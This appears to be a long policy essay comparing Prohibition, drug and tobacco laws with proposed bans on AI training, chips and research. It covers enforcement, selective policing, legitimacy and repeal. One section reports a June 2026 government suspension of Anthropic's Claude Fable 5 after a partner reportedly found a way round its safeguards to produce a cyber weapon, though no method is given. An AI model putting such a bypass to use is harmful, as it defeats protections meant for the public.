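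The surveys depend on people admitting to a crime, and often ask only whether someone has used cannabis recently. People who smoke every day, or outdoors, run a greater risk of arrest than those who smoke at home at weekends. These differences might explain part of the gap, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

The best-known disparity in cocaine cases came from the law itself. In 1986 Congress set a minimum sentence of five years for trafficking 500 grams of powder cocaine or just 5 grams of crack, a smokable form of cocaine. In 2006 about 82 per cent of federal crack defendants were black, compared with 27 per cent of powder defendants. Supporters of the rule said crack was more addictive and its sellers more violent. Congress evidently decided that this did not justify a hundredfold difference, because in 2010 it reduced the ratio to 18 to 1.

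Enforcing a ban consistently is not enough to make it fair, because legislators can draw the line where it hits one group much harder than another. The 1986 law would have had this effect even if judges had applied it to every defendant. Anyone setting a limit on AI chips or research will face the same problem.

### Chip factories and medicine factories

Alexander thinks the indirect costs of controlling AI chips would be small, because a government would mostly deal with factories and large data centres. His evidence is the licensed trade in medicines such as Xanax, an anxiety drug. Pharmacies have to register, accept inspections, protect their stock from thieves and record each sale in a database that doctors can read. Even so, a month's supply costs about $14, and most people who don't make, sell or take Xanax never notice the rules.

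Alexander, a psychiatrist, admits that people who take controlled medicines notice the restrictions a good deal. He describes extra forms, arguments with pharmacists, patients who miss doses because something went wrong, and occasional severe shortages. He thinks AI chips should be easier to regulate because there are fewer factories and larger companies own them.

He also points out that governments and companies already watch people in ways that few of his critics mention. Banks report suspicious payments, and about a dozen OpenAI employees once debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence. They decided against it, and the user later killed eight people in Canada. These examples suggest that some critics are inconsistent, but they don't show that more monitoring would be harmless.

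The comparison with Xanax also leaves out the American law against possessing the drug without a prescription. That law works alongside the rules for factories, and police enforce it on the street. A government could do without a similar law for chips if they rarely left the registered data centres, but if they leaked as they now leak into China, officials would have to look for the people who had them.

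### Limits on what people may own

In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, an answer in the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest letting individuals own about eight unmonitored H100 chips, half the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. They say they take no joy in the proposal and that it would hamper a few people with interesting projects. But they think setting the limit too low would do little harm, while setting it too high could kill everyone.

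Nine H100s cost an estimated $270,000 at least, so the limit would affect hardly any private person today. That could change, because data centre equipment becomes cheap as it ages, and some enthusiasts already build home computers from it. They worry that a limit fixed in 2026 would eventually cover a machine they could run from a wall socket. A limit that falls as algorithms improve would affect them sooner.

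Other critics object to restrictions built into the chips. Under Plan A, the chips in data centres would eventually have software that let either the United States or China halt their work. The plan might later require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips to prevent AI training. Critics doubt they could do this without making the chips worse at everything else, since AI and computer graphics both consist largely of multiplications and additions. A chip would have to monitor its owner's work to distinguish AI training from other uses.

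Defenders of the plan reply that AI chips handle much larger blocks of such arithmetic at once than gaming chips need to, so a regulator could restrict only that feature. This seems right for the chips now on sale. But once there is a legal limit, manufacturers will want to design the most powerful chip it allows, and the regulator may have to keep changing it.

### Who would run the system

Supporters of chip controls often compare chips to uranium. Some critics reply that inspectors can track uranium to a power station without needing to know who uses the electricity. With AI chips, inspectors need to know what the chips are computing, so they may learn something about their users. Officials who controlled most of the world's AI chips could also use that control against political opponents.

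The AI Futures Project's Plan A would give governments physical access to what passes through data centres. It would protect some consumers by forbidding companies to keep records of their conversations. By one critic's reading, that protection would apply in full to at most 100,000 H100s' worth of computing worldwide and in a weaker form to up to 100 million, while up to 100 billion could run without it. If businesses and politicians did most of their thinking with the help of AI, a government with this access could read nearly all of it. The critic expects governments to keep the access and drop the privacy rule, because nothing else in the plan depends on that rule.

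One of the plan's authors replied that Plan A would still work with much more private computing, and even without its ban on new open-weight models. He also argued that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, in which fewer companies and countries would have the strongest AI and the public would know less about it. Another commenter was not persuaded, arguing that for any plan that spreads power widely, there is a similar one that keeps power with the governments carrying out the plan, and that those governments will prefer it.

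The critic also complains that Plan A has no procedure for deciding what to forbid. In the plan's scenario, American regulators want to ban a new training method, Chinese regulators think it is fine, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The plan's author said that his team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better idea. As written, Plan A leaves the most important decisions to a few officials.

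### Policing research

Of the three AI bans, a research ban would be policed most like a drug ban. Two scientists who share a forbidden idea do so willingly, so neither has a reason to report the other. The evidence would be in conversations, notebooks and private computers, and officials could find it only by questioning people, recruiting informers or intercepting messages.

Barnett suggests tracking AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. He notes that this would fail if the researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Why a research ban?*, another part of their book's online supplement. They want the police and intelligence agencies to pursue underground research networks as they would somebody enriching uranium in a garage. They guess that a ban on publishing clever new algorithms would deter 99.9 per cent of people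 and nearly all companies, and that the authorities could deal with the rest.

The amount of policing needed depends on how many people could do the research. If only 2,000 people have the skills, deterring 99.9 per cent of them leaves two, but if any of 30 million software engineers might find something useful, the same rate leaves 30,000, and finding them would mean watching an entire profession. Those who remained would also be the most determined. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect that some people in the industry would carry on whatever anyone said.

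Stuntz's argument suggests that the authorities would catch the people who are easiest to find. Published papers and university laboratories are easy to find, while a secret project inside an army or a large company is much harder to find and probably more dangerous. Officials who pursued the easy cases could end up punishing academics for work that mattered little.

A ban on AI research should involve far fewer people than the war on drugs. American police made about 1.65 million drug arrests in 2018, hundreds of times the number of the world's leading AI researchers. AI researchers can also find other well-paid work, and their research doesn't cause physical dependence as some drugs do.

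### The exempt and the exposed

Drug laws can exempt hospitals with little harm to their purpose, but exempting armies from a ban on superintelligence would defeat the ban's purpose if the danger is that the system escapes human control, because a military system could escape as easily as a commercial one. But states that keep foreign inspectors out of their military data centres may also keep them out of classified research programmes. Barnett finds some hope in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust.

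The countries that write the rules would also have an advantage. MIRI's draft gives American and Chinese inspectors the power to approve medium-sized training runs, so a company in Brazil might need permission from officials it had no vote over. Alexander says Plan A would give middle-sized powers a share of computing power in return for joining. That would partly compensate them, but the United States and China would still have the most influence.

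Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff that small ones can't. Barnett's proposal to limit chip sales to small buyers would make chips easier to track, but it would also leave many small firms renting them from cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft, which sell AI products of their own. Some firms would then depend on their competitors for the chips they need to operate.

Foreign-born researchers have particular reason to worry. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Prosecutors charged several academics with failing to disclose ties to China rather than with spying, and many of these cases collapsed. The cases were close to the pretextual prosecutions that Richman and Stuntz describe. The department ended the programme after complaints that it treated people of Chinese descent as suspects. An official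 who suspected forbidden AI research but couldn't prove it might likewise look for a mistake in a visa or grant application, and would have fewer such mistakes to find if the researcher were a citizen with no foreign ties.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

US government action in June 2026 illustrated these problems on a small scale. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was open to the public and had safeguards to block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Fortune (2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through this programme.

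At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a government licence for any foreign national to use two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes this as a ban on access by all foreign nationals, whether in the United States or abroad, including those employed by Anthropic. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

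The two sides disagree about the reason, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that several weaker models found the same flaws. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic says every model it tested could reproduce it. Anthropic ran these tests itself, so they don't settle the dispute.

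The letter gave the public little help in judging who was right. It didn't mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals from every country and didn't say what the military use was. The essay also argues that answering a foreigner's question over the internet probably doesn't count as an export, since the user never receives the model. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June.

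On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos, in a letter quoted by Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. So some large institutions regained Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, while the public was still waiting for Fable, the safer model. This order was defensible, because the government had approved those institutions and they were using Mythos for defence. It also shows how quickly a restriction can come to favour organisations that officials already know.

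Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, but the filter also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests. It promised the government expanded early access to some future models, along with staff and computing power for testing. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the company also agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for later models.

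The suspension supports Alexander's view that controlling a few companies takes little policing. It took one letter and no home searches. But the government did not have to persuade a judge or publish a rule first. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein thinks this was the first time the department had used export controls to limit access to an AI model. He warns that this kind of control could bar some of the employees needed to fix a safety problem and, in the long run, drive foreign talent away.

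Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. A Cato Institute commentary made a similar complaint and called on Congress to pass a proper framework. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided the legal process is fair and transparent.

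It is unclear whether Commerce singled Anthropic out. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, and OpenAI did so under protest, although it had received a request rather than an order. Neither company had broken a general law, so this was not selective enforcement in the strict sense. But a company subject to a rule made only for it has even less protection than a target of selective enforcement, because it can't point to a public standard and ask why its rivals weren't held to it.

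Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government. A published limit on training compute, like the one in MIRI's draft, would leave officials less room to choose their targets, though inspectors would still decide which runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to approve.

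## Legitimacy and public acceptance

Governments can't watch everybody, so most laws depend on people obeying them when no officer is nearby. A law has legitimacy when the public believes they ought to obey it, apart from any fear of punishment. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divide legitimacy into feeling obligated to obey the authorities and having trust and confidence in them.

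A rule has legitimacy when people think they ought to obey it, which is different from liking it or complying with it. A driver may dislike a speed limit, and vote for someone who promises to raise it, but think she ought to keep to it in the meantime. A shopkeeper who pays protection money to a gang complies, but doesn't think the gang has any right to the money.

A lawful procedure does not guarantee public acceptance. The Eighteenth Amendment had unusually broad formal support for an American law. The House of Representatives approved it by 282 votes to 128, and 46 of the 48 states eventually ratified it. Ohio's legislature ratified it in January 1919, but the state's voters rejected it in a referendum that November by fewer than 500 votes out of about a million. The Supreme Court ruled in *Hawke v. Smith* (1920) that the referendum had no effect, because the Constitution leaves ratification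 to legislatures. Ohioans who had voted no could accept that the ban was lawful and still feel that politicians had imposed it on them.

### Why people obey

The psychologist Tom Tyler did the best-known research on this question. According to a summary by the US Office of Justice Programs (1990), his team interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone in 1984, and 804 of them again a year later. The interviewers asked people what they thought of the police and courts, and how far they obeyed everyday laws, such as those on littering, noise and parking.

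Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* found that people obeyed more if they thought the forbidden act was morally wrong, and also if they thought the law in general deserved respect. The publisher's summary, that people obey because they believe the law is legitimate and not because they fear punishment, is probably too strong. Few people expect a serious penalty for littering, so fear had little chance to matter. People also reported their own behaviour, and may prefer to think they act on principle.

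Tyler's other work suggests that people trust the police and courts more when officials make decisions through fair procedures. Tyler and Mentovich add that relying on threats can weaken people's own commitment to obey.

A ban on alcohol was difficult partly because many Americans in 1920 saw nothing wrong with drinking a glass of beer. To stop them, the government had to rely on their general respect for the law, or on fear of punishment. The law against theft depends little on legitimacy because most people already think theft is wrong.

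An AI training ban would require much less of most people than alcohol and drug bans do, since most people couldn't train a leading model anyway. Sunshine and Tyler, in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, distinguish complying with the law, cooperating with the police, and supporting policies that give the police more power. A training ban would mainly need the third from the public, because voters would have to accept and pay for the inspectors. A ban on using AI would also need millions of people to comply.

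### When people stop reporting violations

In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017), Acemoglu and Jackson model mathematically why some laws fail. They assume that the authorities detect few offences themselves and rely on the public to report the rest. This is realistic for some crimes. In figures they cite on fraud within organisations, tips uncovered 42.2 per cent of cases and law enforcement agencies only 2.2 per cent.

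In the model, each person chooses how much of something to do, such as drinking, and then meets a partner. People dislike departing from their own preference, and also dislike behaving differently from the partner. If a person prefers the level θ but chooses B, and the partner chooses B′, the cost is:

a(B − θ)² + (1 − a)(B − B′)²

Without a law, each person chooses aθ + (1 − a)θ̄, where θ is their own preference and θ̄ is the average preference. The number a lies between 0 and 1, and is small if people care a lot about fitting in.

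Suppose preferences range from 0 to 20 drinks a week, with an average of 10, and a is 0.1. Everyone then ends up close to the norm, from 9 drinks a week for someone who would ideally never drink to 11 for someone who would like 20.

Suppose the government caps drinking at 6 drinks a week. The authorities fine anyone who is reported for exceeding the cap and force them down to it. The lightest drinker in the population has 9 drinks a week, and her friend has 11. If she reports him, he drops to 6 and the gap between them grows from 2 drinks to 3. She prefers the smaller gap, so she keeps quiet. Because she is the lightest drinker, nobody else has a reason to report either. Young people see that nobody will report them, and ignore the law.

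A cap of 10 drinks would work better. She would report her friend, because that would bring him down to 10, only one drink away from her. In this example, nobody reports if the first cap is below 7. In general, nobody reports violations of an abrupt law if the drop from the most moderate people's use to the legal limit is larger than the gap between their use and the heaviest users'. Once people have adjusted to the first cap, the government can lower it again, and a series of small steps can reach the same final limit with everyone obeying.

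The abrupt law eventually has some effect, because people with the mildest preferences start to obey it and report others. But people who break the law can't safely report anyone, since an investigation might expose their own offences, so widespread lawbreaking tends to sustain itself. It can also spread to other crimes. If a strict drug law turns much of a neighbourhood into offenders, fewer people there can safely go to the police about a burglary.

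In a VoxEU article, two economists give duelling as an example of a ban that failed because witnesses wouldn't report it. Louis XIII outlawed duelling in France in 1626, and the crown even executed officers for it. Still, estimates suggest that French officers fought more than 10,000 duels in the last thirty years of Louis XIV's reign, with over 4,000 deaths. Their example of gradual success is smoking, which governments banned first in places such as restaurants and cinemas and later in offices.

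These examples illustrate the model but don't test it. People were also learning that tobacco smoke harms bystanders, which might have made even a sudden smoking ban acceptable. Prohibition doesn't fit the model neatly either, because it was abrupt for New York, but many other states had already banned alcohol themselves.

The argument against abrupt laws applies most clearly to a ban on AI use, because using chatbots is already normal and few people would report a friend for it. It applies less to limits on training. MIRI's proposed limit is abrupt, since many existing models already exceed it, but the argument depends on officials detecting few offences themselves, and they could find a data centre with 10,000 chips without a tip.

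Inspectors would still need reports from engineers and suppliers about smaller or hidden projects. Acemoglu and Jackson find that a stricter law can increase compliance if a person's behaviour does enough harm to the partner who might report it. An engineer who thinks his employer's secret project could kill him has a strong reason to report it, but one who thinks the danger is imaginary has none. Whether reporting works would therefore depend on whether people in the industry believe the danger is real.

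A research ban would probably get fewer reports, because the model predicts that reporting works less well when offenders deal mainly with each other, as smugglers and like-minded scientists do.

### Do unjust laws weaken respect for other laws?

People often say that Prohibition made Americans disrespect the law in general. In *Flouting the Law* (2005), Nadler found that many scholars had assumed unjust laws have this effect but nobody had tested it experimentally, so she ran three experiments.

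In the first, 98 students read newspaper stories about laws on property seizure, income tax and searches of rented flats. One group's stories made the laws seem fair, and the other's made them seem unfair. In what they thought was a separate study, the students then estimated how likely they were to commit eight common offences, such as parking illegally, copying software and eating something in a grocery shop without paying. Those whose stories made the laws seem unfair said they were more likely to commit the offences. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, which is small to moderate.

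The second experiment, with 228 students, used a real case in which a young man did nothing while his friend attacked and murdered a girl. Some students read a just ending, in which he went to prison for a year, and others read an unjust one, in which he went unpunished. They then acted as jurors in the trial of a homeless man who had clearly stolen a shopping trolley and would get life in prison under a "three strikes" law. Acquitting him meant disobeying the judge. The unjust ending had no overall effect, with 43 per cent of those who read it acquitting him, compared with 41 per cent of those who read the just one. Women acquitted more often after the unjust ending and men less often, which Nadler had not expected.

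She repeated the experiment online with 149 adults, and 39 per cent acquitted after reading the unjust ending, compared with 16 per cent after the just one. But 24 per cent of a comparison group who had read neither ending acquitted, and neither result clearly differed from that. So it is hard to tell whether the unjust ending reduced respect for the law or the just ending increased it.

Nadler acknowledges that none of this measured ordinary lawbreaking. The students only said what they might do, and the jurors who acquitted the homeless man were probably trying to be fair rather than to gain anything. She also didn't measure how long the effect lasted. *Moral Spillovers*, a later paper by Mullen and Nadler, did look at behaviour, and found that people who read about a verdict that offended their morals were more likely to keep a borrowed pen.

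The experiments make it plausible that an unpopular AI ban would slightly reduce respect for other laws. But keeping a pen is much less serious than bootlegging, so they can't show whether Prohibition did much damage of this kind. The effect also depends on people thinking the law unjust, and they would have less reason to think so if it hardly affected them.

Laws can also improve attitudes. Nadler (2024), in *Expressive law and social norms*, notes that when a law persuades people that something is wrong, the state needs to do less monitoring and punishing. Supporters of Prohibition hoped it would have this effect, especially on people too young to remember the saloons.

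### What Americans thought of Prohibition

Modern opinion polling began only in the mid-1930s, after repeal. The main evidence on what the public thought before then comes from the Literary Digest, a weekly magazine that mailed millions of ballots to American homes.

In the Literary Digest's 1922 poll on Prohibition, about 39 per cent of those who replied wanted to enforce the law, 41 per cent wanted to allow beer and light wine, and about a fifth wanted repeal. By 1930 support for repeal had doubled to about 40 per cent, and the rest split almost evenly between enforcement and allowing beer and light wine. In 1932 the magazine offered only two choices, and nearly three-quarters of respondents chose repeal.

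The jump in support for repeal between 1930 and 1932 overstates the change in opinion, because the 1932 poll had no separate option for people who wanted only beer and wine. The share who wanted some change rose from about 61 per cent in 1922 to 70 per cent in 1930 and 74 per cent in 1932. On these figures, most respondents already disliked the law in its third year, though few wanted to repeal it. Some had presumably supported a ban on "intoxicating liquors" without expecting Congress to include beer.

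But the polls had serious flaws. The Digest took many of its addresses from telephone directories and car registrations, which left out poorer people, and only about a quarter of those who got a ballot in 1930 returned it. In 1936 the same methods led the magazine to predict that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election, which he won with 61 per cent of the vote.

These flaws could have biased the results on Prohibition in either direction. Many of the people without telephones were immigrants and factory workers in the cities, who tended to oppose the ban. But people who want a law changed may be more likely to post a ballot than those who are content with it. The last poll seems to have been about right. When states elected delegates to decide on repeal in 1933, about 73 per cent of voters chose candidates who supported it.

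The Wickersham Commission, which President Hoover appointed in 1929 to study law enforcement, reported in January 1931 that the public was not adequately observing Prohibition and the government was not adequately enforcing it. The Commission thought a government could enforce such a law only where normally law-abiding people supported it, and that in many large cities they did not. It also noted that the country had adopted the Eighteenth Amendment during World War I, and that people accept restrictions more readily in wartime.

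The commission nevertheless opposed repeal, although most of its eleven members said in separate statements that they wanted to revise or repeal the amendment. It relied on testimony and its members' judgement rather than a survey. Its account still came closer than the Digest's ballot to measuring legitimacy, because it described respectable people who felt free to break the law, not just people who disliked it.

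### Sparing existing models and current smokers

A training ban that left existing models in use would not require normally law-abiding people to give up a habit. Barnett recommends leaving those models in use partly because it makes a ban politically easier.

Some tobacco laws use a similar compromise. In December 2022 New Zealand passed a law that would have banned selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, however old they became. No adult smoker would have lost the right to buy cigarettes. Britain's version, which MPs approved by 366 votes to 41 in March 2025, uses the same birth date and applies from 2027. In November 2025 the Maldives introduced a similar national ban for people born from 2007 onwards. The Maldives ban is too recent to show whether young people will accept such a rule as adults.

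New Zealand never tested its tobacco sales ban, which would have spared current users. A new coalition government repealed the law in February 2024, before the ban took effect. Two smaller parties in the coalition had wanted the repeal, and the finance minister said tobacco tax revenue would help pay for tax cuts. The public hadn't disobeyed the law, and no black market had grown up around it. So sparing current users can't protect a ban from a change of government, particularly if the state earns money from the product.

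A tobacco ban based on birth year permanently gives some adults fewer rights than others, which critics consider unfair, while a ban on AI training would treat all users alike. But current smokers lose nothing under a birth-year ban, whereas current AI users would lose the stronger models that companies would have built. If those models would have found a cure for a disease, the training ban would seriously harm people with that disease. Most of them would never know it, which might make the ban easier to accept.

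### A billion users

Meta said in May 2025 that a billion people used its AI assistant every month, and OpenAI said in October that 800 million used ChatGPT every week. Many people use both, and companies have an incentive to report large numbers, but the total number of users is probably still well over a billion.

Barnett expects the drawbacks of restraint to become more noticeable as people, businesses and armies depend more on AI. Investors are also building data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, so they would lose money if that improvement were halted, even if every existing model stayed online. He thinks this dependence would be hard to reverse. Job losses and criminal misuse could instead turn opinion in favour of restraint.

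In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o as a friend or creative partner, and they found its replacement cold. They protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In February 2026 the company withdrew it from ChatGPT again despite more protests, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has so many users that this could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

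Those protesters wanted to keep an old model, not to get a stronger one. A training ban wouldn't take GPT-4o from anyone, and might give companies a reason to keep older models available longer. A use ban would provoke the same reaction on a much larger scale, and users would have no newer chatbot to move to. But existing models may not satisfy people for decades. They would become outdated unless companies could keep retraining them, which MIRI's draft allows only up to a limit.

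### Polls on superintelligence

Large majorities support slowing or prohibiting the most advanced AI when pollsters ask about it. The table gives three polls from 2025.

| Sponsor and sample | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI; YouGov polled about 2,300 British adults in January | Outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project; 3,128 American adults in April and May | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" | 80% in favour; 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible |
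| Future of Life Institute; 2,000 American adults in September and October | Not developing superhuman AI "until it is proven safe and controllable", or ever | 64% in favour; 5% supported fast, unregulated development |

ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign against superintelligence, so they had a stake in the answers. Gallup's partner is a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of its rivals in technology, which makes the 80 per cent figure more striking. But Gallup asked about safety rules in general, which a person could support while opposing any ban.

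The Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent figure combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who want it once it is safe. Those groups would agree on a ban today but might disagree once a company claimed to have solved the safety problem. The ControlAI result is simpler, but "smarter-than-human" could mean many things, since computers have been better than people at some tasks, such as chess, since the 1990s.

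None of these questions mentioned chip inspections, limits on research or the possibility of missing a medical discovery. The answers show that the public is worried about advanced AI and doesn't trust companies to develop it without rules, but they are much weaker evidence of which law people would accept.

### Why support in a poll may not survive enforcement

Answering a poll requires no sacrifice, and respondents can imagine whatever version of the policy they like, but a law has to be specific. The Superintelligence Statement doesn't define the system it would forbid, just as the Eighteenth Amendment didn't define "intoxicating". Someone who signed the statement to stop a machine that could overpower humanity might be surprised if the resulting treaty banned a new model no more powerful than the chatbot on their phone.

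Enforcement also creates visible victims, such as a university that has to cancel a project or a researcher who loses her job. Selective enforcement can further reduce support for the law. The benefit of a successful ban, by contrast, would be a catastrophe that didn't happen. After twenty years without one, some people would conclude that the ban had worked and others that the danger had never existed, and it would be hard to prove either group wrong.

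The circumstances that produce a ban may also pass, as the wartime mood did after 1918. If governments banned AI training after a frightening accident, voters might lose interest once the accident left the news, while AI companies would still have a strong reason to lobby. Barnett warns that these companies could use their own systems to persuade the public, and cites one that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

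Support can also grow after a law takes effect. Irish smokers' support for a total smoking ban in pubs rose from 13 per cent before the country's 2004 ban to 46 per cent after it. Smokers had found the rule tolerable, and the air was cleaner. A ban on AI training could also become more acceptable if people found that life went on much as before, but it wouldn't have an immediate benefit like clean air.

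### A ban that doesn't need the public's cooperation

A ban on AI training might last even if the public turned against it, because governments could enforce it by controlling a few chip factories and data centres, with hardly any help from local police, witnesses or jurors. Prohibition relied on these groups, and the law became hard to enforce when they stopped cooperating. This frustrated the government, but it also showed politicians that the public no longer accepted the law, and it limited how harshly officials could apply it.

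For someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, this is an advantage, because the ban would survive a temporary loss of public support. But a low rate of violations would then be poor evidence of consent. People who hated the ban might break it as rarely as people who strongly supported it, because neither group would have the chips.

People who wanted to end a ban on AI would have to do it through elections, protests or the courts. New Zealand's voters could change their tobacco law by changing their government. An AI agreement led by the United States and China would bind people in many countries. Most of them can't vote in American elections, and China doesn't hold competitive national elections.

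## Repeal, and what happens after it

A government can end a ban by repealing it, by leaving the law in place but no longer enforcing it, or by replacing it with regulation that lets licensed people do what was forbidden to everyone. A single ban can end in all three ways, as Prohibition did in New York. In 1923 the state repealed its own law for enforcing Prohibition and left the job to the few federal agents there. Prohibition itself was repealed ten years later, and the state then licensed bars and shops.

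### How Prohibition ended

The Eighteenth Amendment was repealed in 1933. A little over three years earlier, Morris Sheppard, the senator who had introduced it, said it had as much chance of repeal as a hummingbird had of flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. He had some reason for confidence, because repeal needed two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so any thirteen states could block it.

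By 1930 the ban had well-organised opponents. The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment got much of its money from a small group of rich businessmen, including Pierre du Pont, who argued that a tax on legal alcohol would let Congress cut income tax. In 1929 Pauline Sabin, a prominent New York Republican, founded the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform, which soon claimed more than a million members. This made it harder for prohibitionists to say, as they often had, that they spoke for wives and mothers.

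The Depression strengthened the tax argument for repeal. Income tax had replaced the lost liquor revenue, but its receipts from individuals and companies fell from about $2.4 billion in 1930 to about $750 million in 1933. Legal brewing promised revenue and jobs. In the year to June 1934, alcohol taxes raised about $260 million, or roughly 9 per cent of federal revenue.

Repeal might have come much later without the Depression. Most people who answered the Literary Digest's poll in 1922 already wanted to weaken or end the ban, so dislike of the law doesn't explain why it ended in 1933 and not years earlier.

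In the 1932 election the Democrats promised repeal, while the Republicans offered a vaguer plan to let the states vote on a revised amendment. Franklin Roosevelt, the Democrat, won 57 per cent of the vote, although most voters probably cared more about the economy than about drink. The outgoing Congress passed the Twenty-first Amendment in February 1933, before he took office. It sent the amendment to specially elected state conventions instead of the state legislatures, where rural and mostly dry districts were overrepresented. Congress has never used this method for any other amendment. The conventions also avoided a repeat of Ohio in 1919, when the legislature approved a ban that the voters rejected.

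The amendment let states keep their own bans on alcohol and made it illegal to bring liquor into a state against that state's laws. Mississippi kept its ban until 1966. Most other states replaced theirs with licences and taxes, and seventeen still run part of the trade as wholesalers or retailers.

### What cities learned from enforcing Prohibition

Repeal also required many people who had supported the ban to change their minds. García-Jimeno (2016) modelled this change in *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*. In his model, how strictly a city enforces Prohibition depends on its residents' moral views about alcohol and on how much crime they think the ban causes. Enforcement then affects crime, which leads residents to revise their beliefs.

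Suppose most voters in a city disapprove of drinking and expect the ban to cause little crime, so the city starts with strict policing. If the murder rate rises, the less committed voters decide that the ban isn't worth the violence, and the city relaxes its enforcement, even if nobody has changed their moral view of drinking.

García-Jimeno fitted the model to records of policing, crime and alcohol laws in American cities. He attributes a 15 per cent increase in the homicide rate to enforcing Prohibition. As cities learned of this effect and relaxed enforcement, the alcohol market recovered to 60 per cent of its earlier size. That is close to Miron and Zwiebel's estimate of drinking in the later Prohibition years. Bootleggers needed time to build their business, but García-Jimeno's results suggest that weaker policing also helped the market recover.

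The model's weak point is that it relies on beliefs inferred from what cities did, because nobody recorded what residents believed. A city that relaxed enforcement because bootleggers had bribed its police might look much like one whose voters had learned from Prohibition. Still, the model explains how a law can go unenforced before it is formally repealed. In a 2011 draft, García-Jimeno suggested that governments adopt many other laws because they underestimate the cost of enforcing them.

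Voters would probably learn about the burdens of enforcing a ban on AI use in a similar way, because police would be searching for people's files and computers. Voters would learn less from a ban on training AI, because inspectors would enforce it in a limited number of data centres.

### Cannabis and Measure 110

Voters in Colorado and Washington legalized cannabis for adults in 2012, and by the end of 2025 twenty-four states had done so. Most of them replaced the ban with licensed growers and shops. Federal law still prohibited the trade, but in 2013 the Justice Department told prosecutors to leave most state-licensed businesses alone. The shops therefore depended on state regulation and a federal policy of non-enforcement, which the department could reverse without Congress.

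In November 2020, 58 per cent of Oregon voters approved Measure 110, which made possessing small amounts of drugs such as heroin and methamphetamine a minor violation with a fine of up to $100. Selling the drugs remained a crime. People could avoid the fine by phoning a helpline for a health screening. The measure also put cannabis tax revenue into treatment.

Few people phoned the helpline, most ignored their fines, and Oregon was slow to hand out the treatment money. Fentanyl was spreading in the state at the same time, and opioid deaths there more than tripled between 2019 and 2022. In 2024 the legislature made possession a crime again, with up to 180 days in jail, though it encouraged counties to offer treatment instead and kept the extra funding.

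Researchers disagree about whether Measure 110 increased overdose deaths. The economist Noah Spencer estimated that it caused 182 additional deaths in 2021. Zoorob and colleagues later accounted for when fentanyl reached each state's drug supply and found no effect. But Oregonians could see people using drugs on the street, and many blamed the measure.

Cannabis users in Colorado could switch to a licensed shop. Oregon's Measure 110 did not legalize sales, so drug users there still had to buy from illegal dealers, whose product was becoming more dangerous. The problems that followed Measure 110 are therefore little evidence against legal sales, and the survival of cannabis legalization does not do much to support removing penalties alone.

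Oregon also shows why repeal doesn't prove that a ban failed. The state stopped punishing drug possession and then reversed itself in under four years, so by that reasoning both policies failed. New Zealand repealed its tobacco law before the sales ban took effect. A ban's survival doesn't prove success either, since the American heroin ban has lasted more than a century and few people on either side of the argument are happy with the results.

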